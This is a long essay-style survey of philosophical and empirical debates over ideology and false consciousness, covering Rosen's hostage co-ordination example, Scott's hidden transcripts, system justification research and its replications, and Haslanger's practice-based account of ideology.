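The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. A Marxist can say that everyone's ideas depend both on their interests and on what they hear, and that these influences agree for an owner but conflict for a weaver. But the Marxist can then no longer predict that the rulers' ideas will prevail, because it would be just as natural to expect weavers with mixed opinions, who praise thrift and hard work but also curse the owner.

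A recent paper, *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, agrees that control of schools, churches and news agencies is a seriously flawed explanation of why the ruling class's ideas spread. It explores another explanation, that they spread because believing them is good for the oppressed. For example, a weaver who thinks hard work always pays off may sleep better and get on better with the foreman. This avoids the inconsistency, since owners and weavers both believe what suits them.

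The weaver's belief that hard work pays apparently serves the weaver's interests, so it is hard to call it "false" in the sense of going against its holder's interests. One could reply that a belief that suits each weaver may harm them all. Each sleeps better for believing that hard work pays, but as long as they all believe it, nobody organises to ask for higher wages. That seems possible, but then weavers hold the belief because it makes their lives easier, and the stability of the mill is a by-product. Rosen could accept all of this without accepting that societies produce the beliefs they need.

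### The hostages and the gunman

Rosen still has to explain why large numbers of people obey a few. He asks readers to imagine hostages held by a lone gunman. Each hostage may know that together they could overpower him, but they can't find a way to act together. Rosen attributes their obedience to this co-ordination problem, not to an irrational acceptance of their captivity.

Lorna Finlayson recounts in *On Mountains and Molehills* (2014) that Rosen added a further point in his 1996 book. A rush can usually succeed without every hostage, as long as enough take part, so each hostage has a reason to leave it to the others.

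Suppose there are ten hostages, and any four of them can overpower the gunman but three cannot. For each hostage, staying captive is worth 0, and going free without fighting is worth 100. Going free after joining the rush is worth 80, because people get hurt in fights, and joining a rush that fails is worth −100. One hostage considers what the other nine might do.

| Other hostages who rush | Her payoff if she rushes | Her payoff if she stays put |
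|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −100 | 0 |
| Exactly 3 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 80 | 100 |

A hostage does better by rushing only if exactly three others rush. With fewer she is shot, and with more she runs a risk that the others would have run for her. If nobody is moving, anyone who goes first loses 100, so all ten stay on the floor, though each would be 80 better off if they all rushed. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only her own behaviour. No hostage thinks the gunman has a right to hold her or overestimates his strength, and a critic who explained the situation would tell them nothing they don't know.

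The hostages also have a better equilibrium, in which four of them rush the gunman and six watch. Nobody would want to switch, because the four prefer fighting to captivity and the six prefer watching to fighting. But they would have to agree on which four should rush without the gunman hearing. In a country of millions, one more rebel almost never changes the outcome, so the temptation to leave it to others is even stronger.

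The example doesn't depend on selfishness. Suppose she would be so ashamed of watching the others fight that freedom gained that way is worth only 70 to her. She then wants to join any rush that will succeed. But if four or more others are rushing, she gains only 10 by joining, and if too few are, she loses 100. Leaving aside the case of exactly three, she should move only if she is more than about 91 per cent sure that enough of the others will, and ten brave and decent people could easily be less sure than that.

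The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath extended this kind of explanation well beyond revolutions. Heath (2000), in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*, writes that theorists introduced the concept of ideology to explain why people help to maintain institutions that oppress them. He thinks the burdens of resistance are usually enough to explain it. Picket lines are "tiresome, difficult, often cold, and sometimes dangerous", and an individual worker might not gain enough from a revolution to make helping worthwhile, even if it would benefit the working class. Barrett (2023), in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, reports that Heath regards it as good evidence of a collective action problem when nearly everybody has come to agree with the critics and nothing changes.

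Heath thinks the explanation is also more respectful, since it doesn't call the oppressed irrational. Buchanan (2024), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, finds this unconvincing. Psychologists have found that irrationality is widespread, and it would be silly to reject their research as patronising. A critic can also attribute sexist illusions to men as well as women, and capitalist illusions to capitalists as well as workers.

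### People who never consider revolt

The hostages know that they could rush the gunman, and they decide against it. Buchanan and Levinson point out that many oppressed people may never consider revolt as an option. Someone who thinks that the social order is natural doesn't consider whether to overthrow it, just as nobody considers whether to abolish winter. She might still have stayed at home if she had weighed the risks of revolt. But she didn't weigh them, so that reasoning can't explain why she stayed at home.

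Buchanan adds that people may fail to see that their society treats them unjustly, perhaps because they blame their poverty on their own laziness. Or they may see the injustice but believe they are too weak to change it. He thinks revolutionaries understand this, and that their early attacks on policemen and officials are often meant to convince the oppressed that they have power. He also notes that shared moral convictions can help people overcome a collective action problem. A soldier who believes he must fight for the revolution whatever the others do doesn't ask whether enough of them will join him.

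So removing an illusion can sometimes change what people do, and Barrett uses game theory to show how. In the hostage example, suppose the gunman has convinced everyone that he has fifteen bullets, when he has two. The hostages expect even a successful rush to be bloody, so they value freedom gained that way at only 40. A hostage who values freedom as an ashamed bystander at 70 would rather leave the rush to others. If she learns the truth, she values a successful rush at 80 and will join if she is confident that the others will, so the hostages still have to co-ordinate.

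Barrett thinks something similar happened in campaigns against foot-binding and female genital mutilation. Many parents had false beliefs about what the practices did, or assumed that they were natural and unalterable. Correcting these beliefs mattered, but it wasn't enough, because a family that stopped alone could suffer badly for it. So campaigners also organised pledges that let families stop together. Both illusion and the need for collective action had helped to keep the practices going.

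These replies are effective against Heath, who thinks that theorists can nearly always do without ideology, but they are much weaker against Rosen. He agrees that people can have false beliefs about their situation, and such beliefs may well keep some of them from rebelling. A defender of the theory he rejects would also have to show that people have those beliefs because the beliefs keep them from rebelling. Buchanan deliberately keeps his own, broader concept of ideology neutral on whether ideologies that support oppression exist because they support it.

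### Is there anything to explain?

Finlayson objects to Rosen from the other direction. She thinks he is wrong about the hostages and, more importantly, about what the theory of ideology is for.

She argues that the free-riding version fails on its own terms. If the hostages are alike and perfectly rational, and know this about each other, they will all reach the same decision. Each should therefore see that either everyone rushes or nobody does. Since they all prefer the first outcome, they will rush. Many game theorists would reject this, because one hostage's decision doesn't cause anybody else's, however similar they are. In any case, real people don't know each other's minds. Finlayson agrees, but says that Rosen must then replace irrationality with ignorance, which is hardly more flattering to the oppressed. That seems a little unfair to him, because a hostage can be unsure what nine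 frightened strangers will do without having any false beliefs.

Finlayson's own version of the example is better suited to politics. To kill the gunman, her hostages must form a human pyramid and reach a button on the ceiling. Even if they are all willing, they have to agree on who takes which position, and until they do, there is no plan for anyone to know about or trust. She also thinks that "free riding" is the wrong name for most people's caution. The first few to resist may be shot, jailed or ruined, and a person who declines to be a martyr isn't taking advantage of the others.

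Given such obstacles, Finlayson says, it isn't very surprising that oppressed people seldom revolt. People generally pursue their interests when they can, but very often they can't. Being puzzled by this is like knowing that unsupported objects fall and wondering why everything isn't on the floor. She allows that some people may obey when they could safely do otherwise, and she thinks ideology is a good candidate for explaining these cases. She also grants that it would count against the theory if ideology played no part in explaining why revolutions are rare. But she denies that the theory is meant to explain why they are rare. She sees it as a general account of how ideas relate to material life and serve particular interests, one that applies to philosophers as much as to factory workers. It might help to explain why British women had to wait so long for equal voting rights, or why a colleague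 rejects a conclusion despite evidence that would normally persuade him.

If she is right, showing that hostages can be passive without illusions does not make the theory redundant. But this broader theory explains ideas by the interests they serve, so Rosen can still ask for the mechanism. The colleague's motives may be easy to guess, but it is harder to say whether and how an interest shared by millions of men affected what millions of women thought about the vote.

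*Ideology vs. Collective Action* argues that neither explanation is better in general, and that we have to decide case by case which better explains why a particular oppressive system lasted. It helps to look at what people do when acting is safe and doesn't depend on anyone else. A hostage who could press a silent alarm under her chair, unseen, would press it. If she didn't, the difficulty of organising a rush couldn't explain her inaction. A secret ballot gives citizens a similar but weaker chance, since a single vote rarely decides anything. The workers who voted for the Nazis had that chance and did more than stay passive, and the hostage example doesn't explain their votes.

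Rosen wouldn't claim that it does. He separates the question of why people comply from the question of why they are sometimes irrational about politics, and thinks that liberal philosophers have badly neglected the second. He thinks that inborn irrationality must be an important part of the explanation, but not all of it, because political irrationality has varied so much between societies. Another important part is that illusions can benefit people, for instance by making them feel better, but this also leaves some irrationality unexplained. A gambler may enjoy believing that the wheel will stop on his number, but he would be foolish to bet his house on it, and in most cases false beliefs harm the people who hold them in the long run. Rosen hopes that a better theory will develop between these two explanations and treat illusions as the attempts of particular people at a particular time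 to make sense of their situation.

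## Do subordinate groups accept values that serve those above them?

Rosen's example of hostages shows that people can obey without belief, but not how often they do. Obedience looks the same whether or not people believe, so we need other evidence about what subordinate people think.

### The dominant ideology thesis

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "dominant ideology thesis" holds that in any stable class society the ruling class forms beliefs that serve its rule, and the classes below stay there because they largely adopt those beliefs. The British sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner attacked this view in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980).

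The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner agreed that ruling classes have ideologies, but doubted that the people below had absorbed them. Medieval peasants could rarely read, and many of their priests were barely educated. The Church's rules on marriage and legitimate birth mattered more to landowning families, who had to settle which son would inherit. On this account, Christian doctrine did much more to unite the nobility than to keep the peasants obedient. The three sociologists explained workers' obedience under capitalism chiefly by what Marx called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations, meaning that people without property have to work for someone who has some.

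In 1970 the sociologist Michael Mann compared British and American surveys and found that workers tended to agree with the dominant outlook when a question was general, but to disagree when it concerned their own lives. For example, a worker might agree that anyone can get ahead by working hard, but deny that anyone at his factory ever had. Mann concluded that liberal democracies are stable partly because most workers have no consistent outlook, so stability doesn't require them to share their rulers' values.

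The medieval part of the case is weaker, because peasants left few records of what they thought. When they rebelled, they often declared their loyalty to the king and blamed his ministers. This looks like sincere belief in monarchy, but it was also prudent, because defeated rebels could claim they had only been trying to help the king.

### What people say when their superiors are absent

The American political scientist James C. Scott tried to get past what poor people say out of caution by living among them. From 1978 to 1980 he studied a Malaysian rice village of about seventy households, which he called Sedaka. Rich farmers there had begun to hire combine harvesters, and the poor had lost much of the harvest work they lived on. The poor were mostly polite in front of the rich, but among themselves they called them stingy and told stories about the worst of them. Some stole rice at night.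 Women who transplanted rice in gangs tried to withhold their labour from farmers who had hired the machines, but gave up when the farmers talked of bringing in outsiders.

Scott described this in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) and extended the argument to slaves, serfs and untouchables in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He called the interaction between the powerful and their subordinates the "public transcript", and what subordinates say out of hearing of the powerful the "hidden transcript". A historian who reads only the landlord's letters will conclude that the tenants were contented, because the tenants made sure to appear so to the landlord.

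Scott distinguished two versions of false consciousness. In the "thick" version, subordinates believe in the values that justify their position. In the "thin" version, which *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* quotes, they merely think that the social order is "natural and inevitable". Scott found the thin version more plausible but rejected both. He pointed out that people who have never seen another social order can still imagine their own turned upside down, as they do in folk tales and at carnivals. He allowed for exceptions, such as people who expect to rise to the top in time, or prisoners whose guards keep them from talking to one another.

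His fieldwork is good evidence that politeness does not imply consent, but it is less clear how much the villagers rejected. They complained that the rich no longer gave them work, charity and feasts, as decent rich people should. They were judging particular landowners by a standard the landowners professed, which someone can do without objecting to landownership. People also perform for their equals, so a labourer who liked her employer might well have kept quiet about it among her workmates.

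The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how a government that almost everybody dislikes can appear popular until the week it falls. Suppose all ten people in an office privately despise the director. Two will say so once one other person has, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for all nine others. Nobody speaks, so a visitor would report unanimous support. If one of the first two then loses her temper and complains, the other joins her, then the third person does, and soon all ten are complaining, although nobody's opinion of the director has changed.

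Something like this seems to have happened in East Germany in 1989. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. They knew their own discontent but had misjudged their neighbours'.

Kuran thought that when nobody criticises an institution in public, people stop hearing the criticisms, and the next generation may sincerely believe what their parents only pretended to believe. If so, outward compliance may help to produce belief later, even though it is poor evidence of belief today.

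### A motive to defend the system

The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that many people accept arrangements that harm them because they want to think well of the social system they live in. According to their system justification theory, people also want to think well of themselves and their own group. A banker can satisfy all three wishes at once, but they conflict for a cleaner, because if the system is fair, her low pay may reflect badly on her and on people like her. The theory predicts that she will sometimes keep her good opinion of the system and think less of herself or her group.

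In a 2003 experiment, Aaron Kay and Jost found that people who had just read about someone poor but happy rated society as fairer than those who had read about someone poor and unhappy. In an earlier experiment, Jost asked students to do a short writing task and decide what they should earn for it. Women paid themselves less than men did, although independent judges saw no difference in the quality of the work. The reading experiment shows that a story can shift people's answers for a few minutes. The pay experiment is closer to the theory's subject, but it doesn't show that the women wanted to defend the existing order, because they may simply have relied on what they knew women usually earn.

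Other evidence comes from tests that measure how quickly people pair pictures of a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. *Moderators of Intergroup Evaluation in Disadvantaged Groups* covers more than 700,000 online participants in 14 countries. On average, members of disadvantaged groups favoured the better-placed group on these tests, but when asked directly, they favoured their own group or neither. The effects were small for individuals and medium-sized for whole groups, and the paper reports them as overall support for the theory. However, a quick association may reflect what someone has often heard rather than what she believes.

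As *Pressured to be proud?* explains, system justification theorists think that disadvantaged people conceal their low opinion of their own group because others expect them to be proud of it. Scott holds the reverse view, that they conceal their defiance from their superiors. Both kinds of concealment surely occur. But a researcher who can choose between them after seeing people's answers can explain any result, so researchers need independent evidence of who is hiding what.

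The theory's boldest prediction is the "status-legitimacy hypothesis", which Jost and three colleagues put forward in 2003. It says that under some conditions the disadvantaged will defend the system more than the advantaged do. A cleaner may recognise that the system holds her back and that she helps sustain it by putting up with it. Holding both thoughts is uncomfortable, and she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair. The effect should be strongest in unequal countries that prize merit and protect civil liberties, because there she can't easily say that she had no choice. In the American surveys the researchers used, poor respondents were more likely than rich ones to say that large differences in pay are needed to make people work hard.

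### Do the disadvantaged defend it most?

Larger surveys have mostly found the opposite. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with a total of 151,794 respondents. People of low status were usually either less likely than people of high status to see the system as legitimate, or about as likely. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists Brandt's study as a failed replication of the 2003 paper.

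Mark Brandt then joined researchers in many countries to look for conditions under which the prediction holds. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) asked 12,788 people in 30 countries to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder, from the worst off in their country to the best off. It combined four measures of legitimacy, including trust in government and confidence in institutions such as the courts and banks. People on the top rung scored higher than people on the bottom one by 15 per cent of the scale. The researchers tested eight factors that might reverse this, including self-esteem, inequality and civil liberties. Some shrank the gap, but none reversed it. Most participants were university students, though, so those who placed themselves on the low rungs may not represent people in low-status jobs.

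Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, surveyed a broader sample of 24,009 adults in 42 countries and registered their predictions in advance. Participants rated statements such as "In general, I find society to be fair" from 1 to 7. Richer and better-educated people agreed slightly more (the coefficients for income and education were both 0.06), and women agreed less than men. Together, income, education, age and gender explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers. In some countries, including Peru, Pakistan, Morocco and Kenya, people with higher status on some measures approved of society less. According to system justification theory, this effect should be strongest in rich, free, merit-minded societies, which most of these countries are not.

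Buchel and colleagues (2021) did find evidence for the prediction in a survey of 48,802 people in 28 countries, particularly where inequality was high. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues plotted the same data in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis* (2025) and found that higher-status people often approved of the system more, even in very unequal countries. Inequality sometimes narrowed the gap between high- and low-status people, which may be what the original analysis detected. But the gap could narrow while the poor still approved less than the rich in every country.

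Kesberg, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *Finding (dis-)advantaged system justifiers*, suspected that averages hide differences between groups of people. They used a statistical method to sort 5,157 people in France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom by how their answers were related. Lower status went with more approval of the economic system in a group containing 24 per cent of respondents, as the theory predicts, but with less approval in another containing 33 per cent. For the other 43 per cent, the results differed between education, income and a sense of getting less than they deserve. The 24 per cent includes well-off people who disapprove of the system, because they also fit the predicted pattern, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Europeans defend a system that harms them. People in the 24 per cent group also noticed inequality less than those in the 33 per cent group,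 whereas the theory predicts that noticing inequality makes people defend the system.

Kesberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Trump and White tested that last claim directly by varying how unequal they told participants society was. Participants who heard that society was more unequal rated it as less fair.

Even if the boldest prediction fails, some disadvantaged people do approve of the system. A rival explanation is that they expect to gain from it. Owuamalam (2021) reports in *Why do women support socio‐economic systems that favour men more* that women supported such systems mostly when they hoped for more equality in future. Using European surveys of 84,572 people, Owuamalam, Caricati and Spears report in *Further evidence that system justification amongst the disadvantaged is positively related to superordinate group identification* that disadvantaged people approved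 more if they identified with a wider group that includes the advantaged, such as the nation. A woman who identifies with her country, for example, may defend its institutions because she thinks of them as hers.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either account. System justification theorists expect poor people who identify strongly with the poor to approve less of the system, while some of their rivals expect them to approve more, because they hope the whole group will rise. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 84 papers covering 395,855 people, found a correlation of about 0.01 in low-status groups, which is effectively zero. The 2025 thesis *Across borders and time* followed New Zealanders through the 2023 election and found that approval mostly tracked whether their side had won. But among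 disadvantaged people whose side had lost, a sense that the system was under threat better explained why they kept defending it, as system justification theory would suggest.

### Schools, newspapers and wants

Marxists usually say that subordinate people get their beliefs from schools and the press. In *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued that schools prepare children for work by accustoming them to bells, ranks and orders. The strongest challenge to this view comes from observing pupils, as the sociologist Paul Willis did when he followed twelve working-class boys in an English industrial town for *Learning to Labour* (1977). The boys despised their teachers, mocked the obedient pupils and saw no point in qualifications. Although they had rejected the school's values, they still ended up at the bottom, in factory jobs, partly because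 they thought office work was for the sort of boy they had mocked.

Brian Kogelmann collects evidence about the press in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, including a study of Nazi radio by Maja Adena and colleagues. In places with a history of anti-Semitism, better radio reception was associated with more anti-Semitism. In places without one, an increase of one standard deviation in radio access was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations of Jews and 45 per cent fewer letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*. Russian television had a similar effect in north-eastern Ukraine in 2014. It won votes for pro-Russian candidates where they were already popular, but lost them votes in precincts where they had previously received less than 30 per cent. When Fox News reached an American town before the 2000 election, support for George W. Bush rose by 2.6 per cent among Republicans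 and fell by 0.5 per cent among Democrats.

Kogelmann concludes that propaganda mostly hardens what people already think. That seems right for a new radio station or a single election. But parents, priests and schoolteachers may have spent generations forming those views, and studies of a few years' exposure to propaganda can't rule that out.

People may also stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes are sour as a model for "adaptive preferences", wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person noticing. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. It found that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were among the worst-off people in that society. Sen thought the widows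 had learned not to expect good health.

People who say they are content may only have learned not to complain. A woman may say she is well because she knows nobody will pay for a doctor, and still want to see one. The philosopher Uma Narayan described women in a secluded Muslim community in Delhi who knew well how the veil limited their comfort, schooling and freedom to move about, but who also valued the respect it brought. They were knowingly making the best of bad options. It is hard to tell whether people have lost a desire or only stopped voicing it, even by offering them something better. A widow who sees a doctor as soon as a free clinic opens may always have wanted to, or may have begun to want to when it became possible.

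### Believing because it helps

Kogelmann raises another objection to explaining belief by who owns the newspapers. Suppose that mill owners own both papers in a town, and one paper already praises mill owners. If many weavers would rather read the truth about the mill, the owner of the other paper can make money by printing it. Mill owners as a class would do better if neither paper printed it, but each paper's owner has a reason to do so, just as a firm in a price-fixing agreement has a reason to undercut the others. Kogelmann infers that if both papers still praise the mill, the weavers must want to read that praise.

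The inference requires real competition. It doesn't apply where the government licenses newspapers, and it is weak where papers depend on advertising, since poor readers are worth little to advertisers. But where people can choose what to read and watch, control of the press is not enough without the audience's cooperation.

Kogelmann suggests that subordinate people benefit from believing that their position is fair or unavoidable, because the belief spares them painful thoughts. A weaver can please the foreman by pretending to believe that the mill treats her fairly, but if she really believes it, she also avoids the humiliation of thinking that she is being used. Similarly, a woman who believes that her place is in the home, or that no other arrangement is possible, doesn't dwell on the life she might have had or feel humiliated that she gave up a career for a husband who would never have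 done the same.

The belief that effort pays may also motivate people to work, according to a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In a country with little welfare, people must work hard to stay out of poverty, and this belief makes that easier. In a country with high taxes and generous benefits, the belief is less useful, and it is more useful to believe that everyone needs protection from bad luck. The model would explain why 60 per cent of Americans but only 26 per cent of Europeans think that the poor are lazy, although mobility is similar. Between 1984 and 1999, 34 per cent of Americans with middling incomes moved up into the top two fifths, as did 31 per cent of Germans.

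People can't choose to believe what suits them, but they can look harder for evidence on one side. Kogelmann mentions people at risk of Huntington's disease, most of whom avoid the test and underestimate their risk. This has limits, since a woman whom the law forbids to vote or own property can't avoid noticing that it treats her unequally. She might still persuade herself that the sexes have "natural" roles, because it is so unclear what evidence would count against this.

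If this is right, the benefit should show up in how people feel, but on average it is tiny. Vargas Salfate, Spielmann and Briley (2024), in *Supporting the status quo is weakly associated with subjective well-being*, combined 1,627 studies with about 1.86 million participants. They found a correlation of 0.07 between supporting the status quo and well-being, so each accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in the other. They found no evidence that the correlation differed between high- and low-status groups. The correlation also doesn't show that the belief does people good, since contented people may judge society more kindly. There is more support for Kogelmann's view in *Is the belief in meritocracy palliative for members of low status groups?* by McCoy, Wellman and colleagues (2013), who report that believing in merit benefits the self-esteem and physical health of low-status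 Americans by giving them a sense of control. Kogelmann could add that the belief might help a weaver win promotion without making her happier.

His account strengthens the criticism that the weaver holds her belief for bad reasons. She believes that effort pays because she needs to, which is no evidence that it does, and nobody had to indoctrinate her. But the account weakens the criticism that her belief exists because it serves the mill owner, since his gain is only a by-product. The same process can also produce beliefs that don't serve owners at all, such as the European belief that luck decides who is rich, which helps to keep taxes high. Mobility is so similar on the two continents that Americans and Europeans can't both be right about it, but the power of the rich alone can't explain either side's mistake.

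She might also keep the belief after learning why she holds it. She could reply that she never meant it as a theory of the labour market, only as something to tell herself on a Monday morning. The critic can then correctly say that it is a poor reason to vote against unemployment benefits, but that doesn't count against her telling it to herself.

Kogelmann also thinks that the critic may harm her. Suppose she would rate life after the system's fall at 100, life under it with the comforting belief at 40, and life under it without the belief at 30. If persuading her and her friends has a probability *p* of bringing the system down, its expected value to each of them is 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*). That exceeds 40 only if *p* is more than one in seven, and a small group of converts will rarely have that good a chance. One could reply that knowing the truth is better even if it hurts, and Kogelmann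 doesn't claim to know how to settle the matter.

### How much acceptance is there?

People near the bottom generally approve of their society somewhat less than people near the top, and most people in these surveys did not approve of it strongly. In the study by Valdes and colleagues, the average score was about 3.6 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. In the one by Brandt and colleagues, the average on the main scale was −0.64, where −3 meant strong disagreement that society is fair and 3 meant strong agreement. These averages are consistent with many poor people thinking that society is fair, but they don't suggest that the population as a whole is deluded.

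The surveys probably miss the people who matter most to the theory. Valdes and colleagues recruited through an online panel and surveyed three African countries only in English, so they are unlikely to have reached many landless labourers. Fear could also have inflated approval in some countries. If it had done so on a large scale, scores would probably be higher where people have fewer civil liberties, but Valdes and colleagues found no significant relation.

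Much of the approval they did find was conditional. People on both the left and the right thought better of the system in countries where their own side was in government. Someone whose approval depends on who won the last election has not accepted the system as natural and inevitable.

People can also accept a value without believing that society lives up to it. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that Americans of every status endorsed the system's ideals more to promote a better system than to defend the existing one. Those of low status were more likely to notice that the system fell short of its ideals, and were less satisfied with it. Mann had found roughly the same thing in the older surveys. Adorno hoped criticism would start from this position, and these people seem to have reached it without a critic.

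These surveys measure approval of a whole society. *System justification and democracy* points out that the standard scale mixes the economy, the political system and love of country, so a patriot who thinks wages are unfair gets a middling score. The scale also has no questions about families. A woman who thinks her government is corrupt and her employer dishonest may still take it for granted that her husband should decide where they live, and none of these surveys would have recorded that belief.

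## What changes if ideology lies in social practices, as Haslanger holds?

Researchers who use surveys of this kind look for ideology in what people say they believe. Most philosophers have also looked for it in beliefs. Burch and Rautenberg (2024), in *Ideology as Modes of Being-With*, describe as dominant the view that an ideology is a system of beliefs.

The American philosopher Tommie Shelby defends a careful version of the view that ideology consists of beliefs. By his definition, which Haslanger (2017) quotes in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, an ideology is a widely held, loosely connected set of beliefs and implicit judgments that misrepresent important social facts and thereby create or preserve injustice. He considers racism such an ideology and thinks its central illusion is the belief that races exist. A critic can therefore use science and ordinary reasoning to show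 that racist beliefs are false or badly supported, and a theory of justice (Shelby uses John Rawls's) to show that what they uphold is unjust.

Shelby says that ideologies work through illusion, so an unjust arrangement would become less stable, other things being equal, if people widely recognised the illusion. He lists things that may prevent this, such as economic conditions and a dominant class's control of the media, and he doesn't expect a lecture on genetics to convert racists.

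Haslanger agrees with Shelby that racism is ideological, that ideologies sustain injustice, and that to call something ideology is to criticise it. She disagrees with him about the role of beliefs. If racial inequality persists in the United States because many people hold racist beliefs, we still need to know why so many people hold them. The beliefs are false, so people can't hold them because they have noticed the truth. Shelby says that people absorb them from their upbringing and the media, but Haslanger asks what exactly they absorb.

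Haslanger thinks ideology must be more than beliefs, because people can disagree and still share an ideology. Suppose one neighbour says that a young woman's behaviour was chaste and another says it wasn't. They have opposite beliefs, but both judge her by chastity, a concept their culture has given them. Beliefs can also change while behaviour stays much the same. Families might keep their daughters at home in one century because they think God wills it and in the next because they think the streets are dangerous.

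### Shared meanings and what people do with them

Haslanger starts from social practices, by which she means patterns of behaviour that people learn from one another and that help them manage things they value, such as food, money and care. To take part, people need shared concepts, symbols, stories and expectations about who does what. She calls this stock of shared meanings a "cultural technē", from the Greek word for craft or skill. It works somewhat like a language, in that knowing English doesn't determine what someone will say but lets her say things others will understand.

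Haslanger's example is an ear of corn, which may be food, merchandise or a religious symbol. A cook boils it, a trader strips and ships the kernels, and a worshipper dries it and hangs it in a place of honour. What people do with the corn can change what it means to them. If a company offers a high price for corn to make ethanol, farmers who need cash may begin to grow it for fuel, and their children may come to think of it as something to sell.

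In the patriarchal household, the daughters could learn their places in the same way, without learning any doctrine about fathers. A daughter knows which chair is her father's and that a "good girl" clears the plates. She knows that interrupting him is rude and that nobody minds if he interrupts her. She acts on this as unthinkingly as she forms sentences, and her little sister learns it by watching.

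Everyone needs some cultural technē, but it becomes ideology when it guides people into unjust practices. Haslanger (2023), in *Practice Theory as a Tool for Critical Social Theory*, describes two ways this can happen. Its shared meanings may keep people from seeing what is valuable, or they may organise people unjustly around things that really are valuable. Someone who thinks of a pig only as pork, for example, may never consider that its suffering matters. Housework illustrates the second. Haslanger points out that even couples who sincerely believe in equality leave women with far more than their share of cleaning and care. Both partners rightly value a clean kitchen and a fed child, and the injustice lies in who does the work.

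Haslanger calls her account functionalist because a cultural technē counts as ideology by virtue of what it does. This commits her to less than the theory Rosen attacked. Gardeners call a plant a weed because it gets in their way, without thinking it grew for that purpose. Likewise, one can call a set of meanings ideology because it sustains injustice, without claiming that it exists for that reason. Marxists usually care about an ideology's origin and the role of economic relations in explaining it. The Leiter Reports blog post *Philosopher Sally Haslanger (MIT) on her sense of "ideology"* points out that the origin doesn't matter on Haslanger's account, and that she gives economic relations no special role in explaining ideology.

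Haslanger compares racial inequality to the temperature of a room with a thermostat. When one part of the system changes, she says, adjustments elsewhere preserve the hierarchy, as when segregation followed slavery, and mass incarceration and ghettos followed segregation. She adds that the setting on the dial can't explain a steady temperature by itself, because the heating has to work too. The social counterpart of the heating is the loop between meanings and material things. Officials put toxic waste in poor Black neighbourhoods and good schools in white suburbs, people see this and conclude that each group deserves what it gets, and the next decision follows the same pattern.

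That mechanism is real, and it could explain why an unequal arrangement lasts. It is less clear that it explains why a similar arrangement would replace an abolished one. Rosen could fairly ask who brought in the new arrangement and why, and the answer might have more to do with landowners who wanted cheap labour than with a system that corrects itself.

### When it is true that crop-tops are cute

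Haslanger (2007), in *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!*, imagines a twelve-year-old who asks her parents for a crop-top like her friend's. They refuse because they think the fashion sexualises girls her age and marginalises heavier girls. She answers that everyone knows crop-tops are cute and that she doesn't want to be a dork. They reply that crop-tops are not cute and that she won't be a dork in her track suit.

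The parents have a point, but their daughter knows more about her school than they do. Her classmates make someone a dork by treating them as one, and they treat girls in track suits as dorks. The parents can't refute her by saying that this is only what seventh-graders think, just as they couldn't show that a banknote is worthless by saying that it is only paper.

Haslanger turns this into a puzzle. The daughter should believe that girls in track suits are dorks at this school, because it is true. But she also shouldn't believe it, because girls like her make it true by believing it, and it would be better if it were false.

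Haslanger partly accepts the answer that "should" has two meanings here, so that the daughter should hold the belief given the evidence but morally should not. She thinks this answer is not enough, though. The daughter can't change her mind at will, so if her parents threatened to halve her allowance, she could only look for reasons to agree with them or lie. There also seems to be something wrong with the belief itself. If she had said that the girls in track suits were all on the track team, her parents would not have objected to the distinction between team members and other girls. Both distinctions sort pupils into real social groups, but the one between cute girls and dorks seems to involve an illusion.

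To explain how both sides can be right, Haslanger borrows an idea from John MacFarlane. Fred says that the oatmeal is yummy and Ginger says it isn't. Each is right by his or her own taste, but they still disagree, because no single standard of taste makes them both right. Haslanger replaces personal taste with a person's "social milieu", the social structures in which she lives. "Crop-tops are cute" is then true when judged from the seventh-grade milieu and false when judged from the parents' milieu. A girl who wore last year's fashion could still be wrong about what is cute at her own school, so cuteness isn't a private matter.

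The parents can therefore accept that the claim is true at school and still criticise the practice that makes it true. They object to classing girls as cute or dorky by whether they are willing to wear revealing clothes. More radical parents might refuse to use the two words except in quotation marks, to avoid helping to sustain the distinction.

This still doesn't explain why the parents' milieu should count for more than the daughter's. She might change her mind in a different milieu, but she might also pick up a worse fashion there. Haslanger considers whether some milieus are better at finding things out, but a bad practice can be perfectly reliable about facts it creates. If the seventh grade has a rule that everyone must agree with Hannah about what is cute, whatever Hannah calls cute becomes cute, and girls who follow the rule are never wrong.

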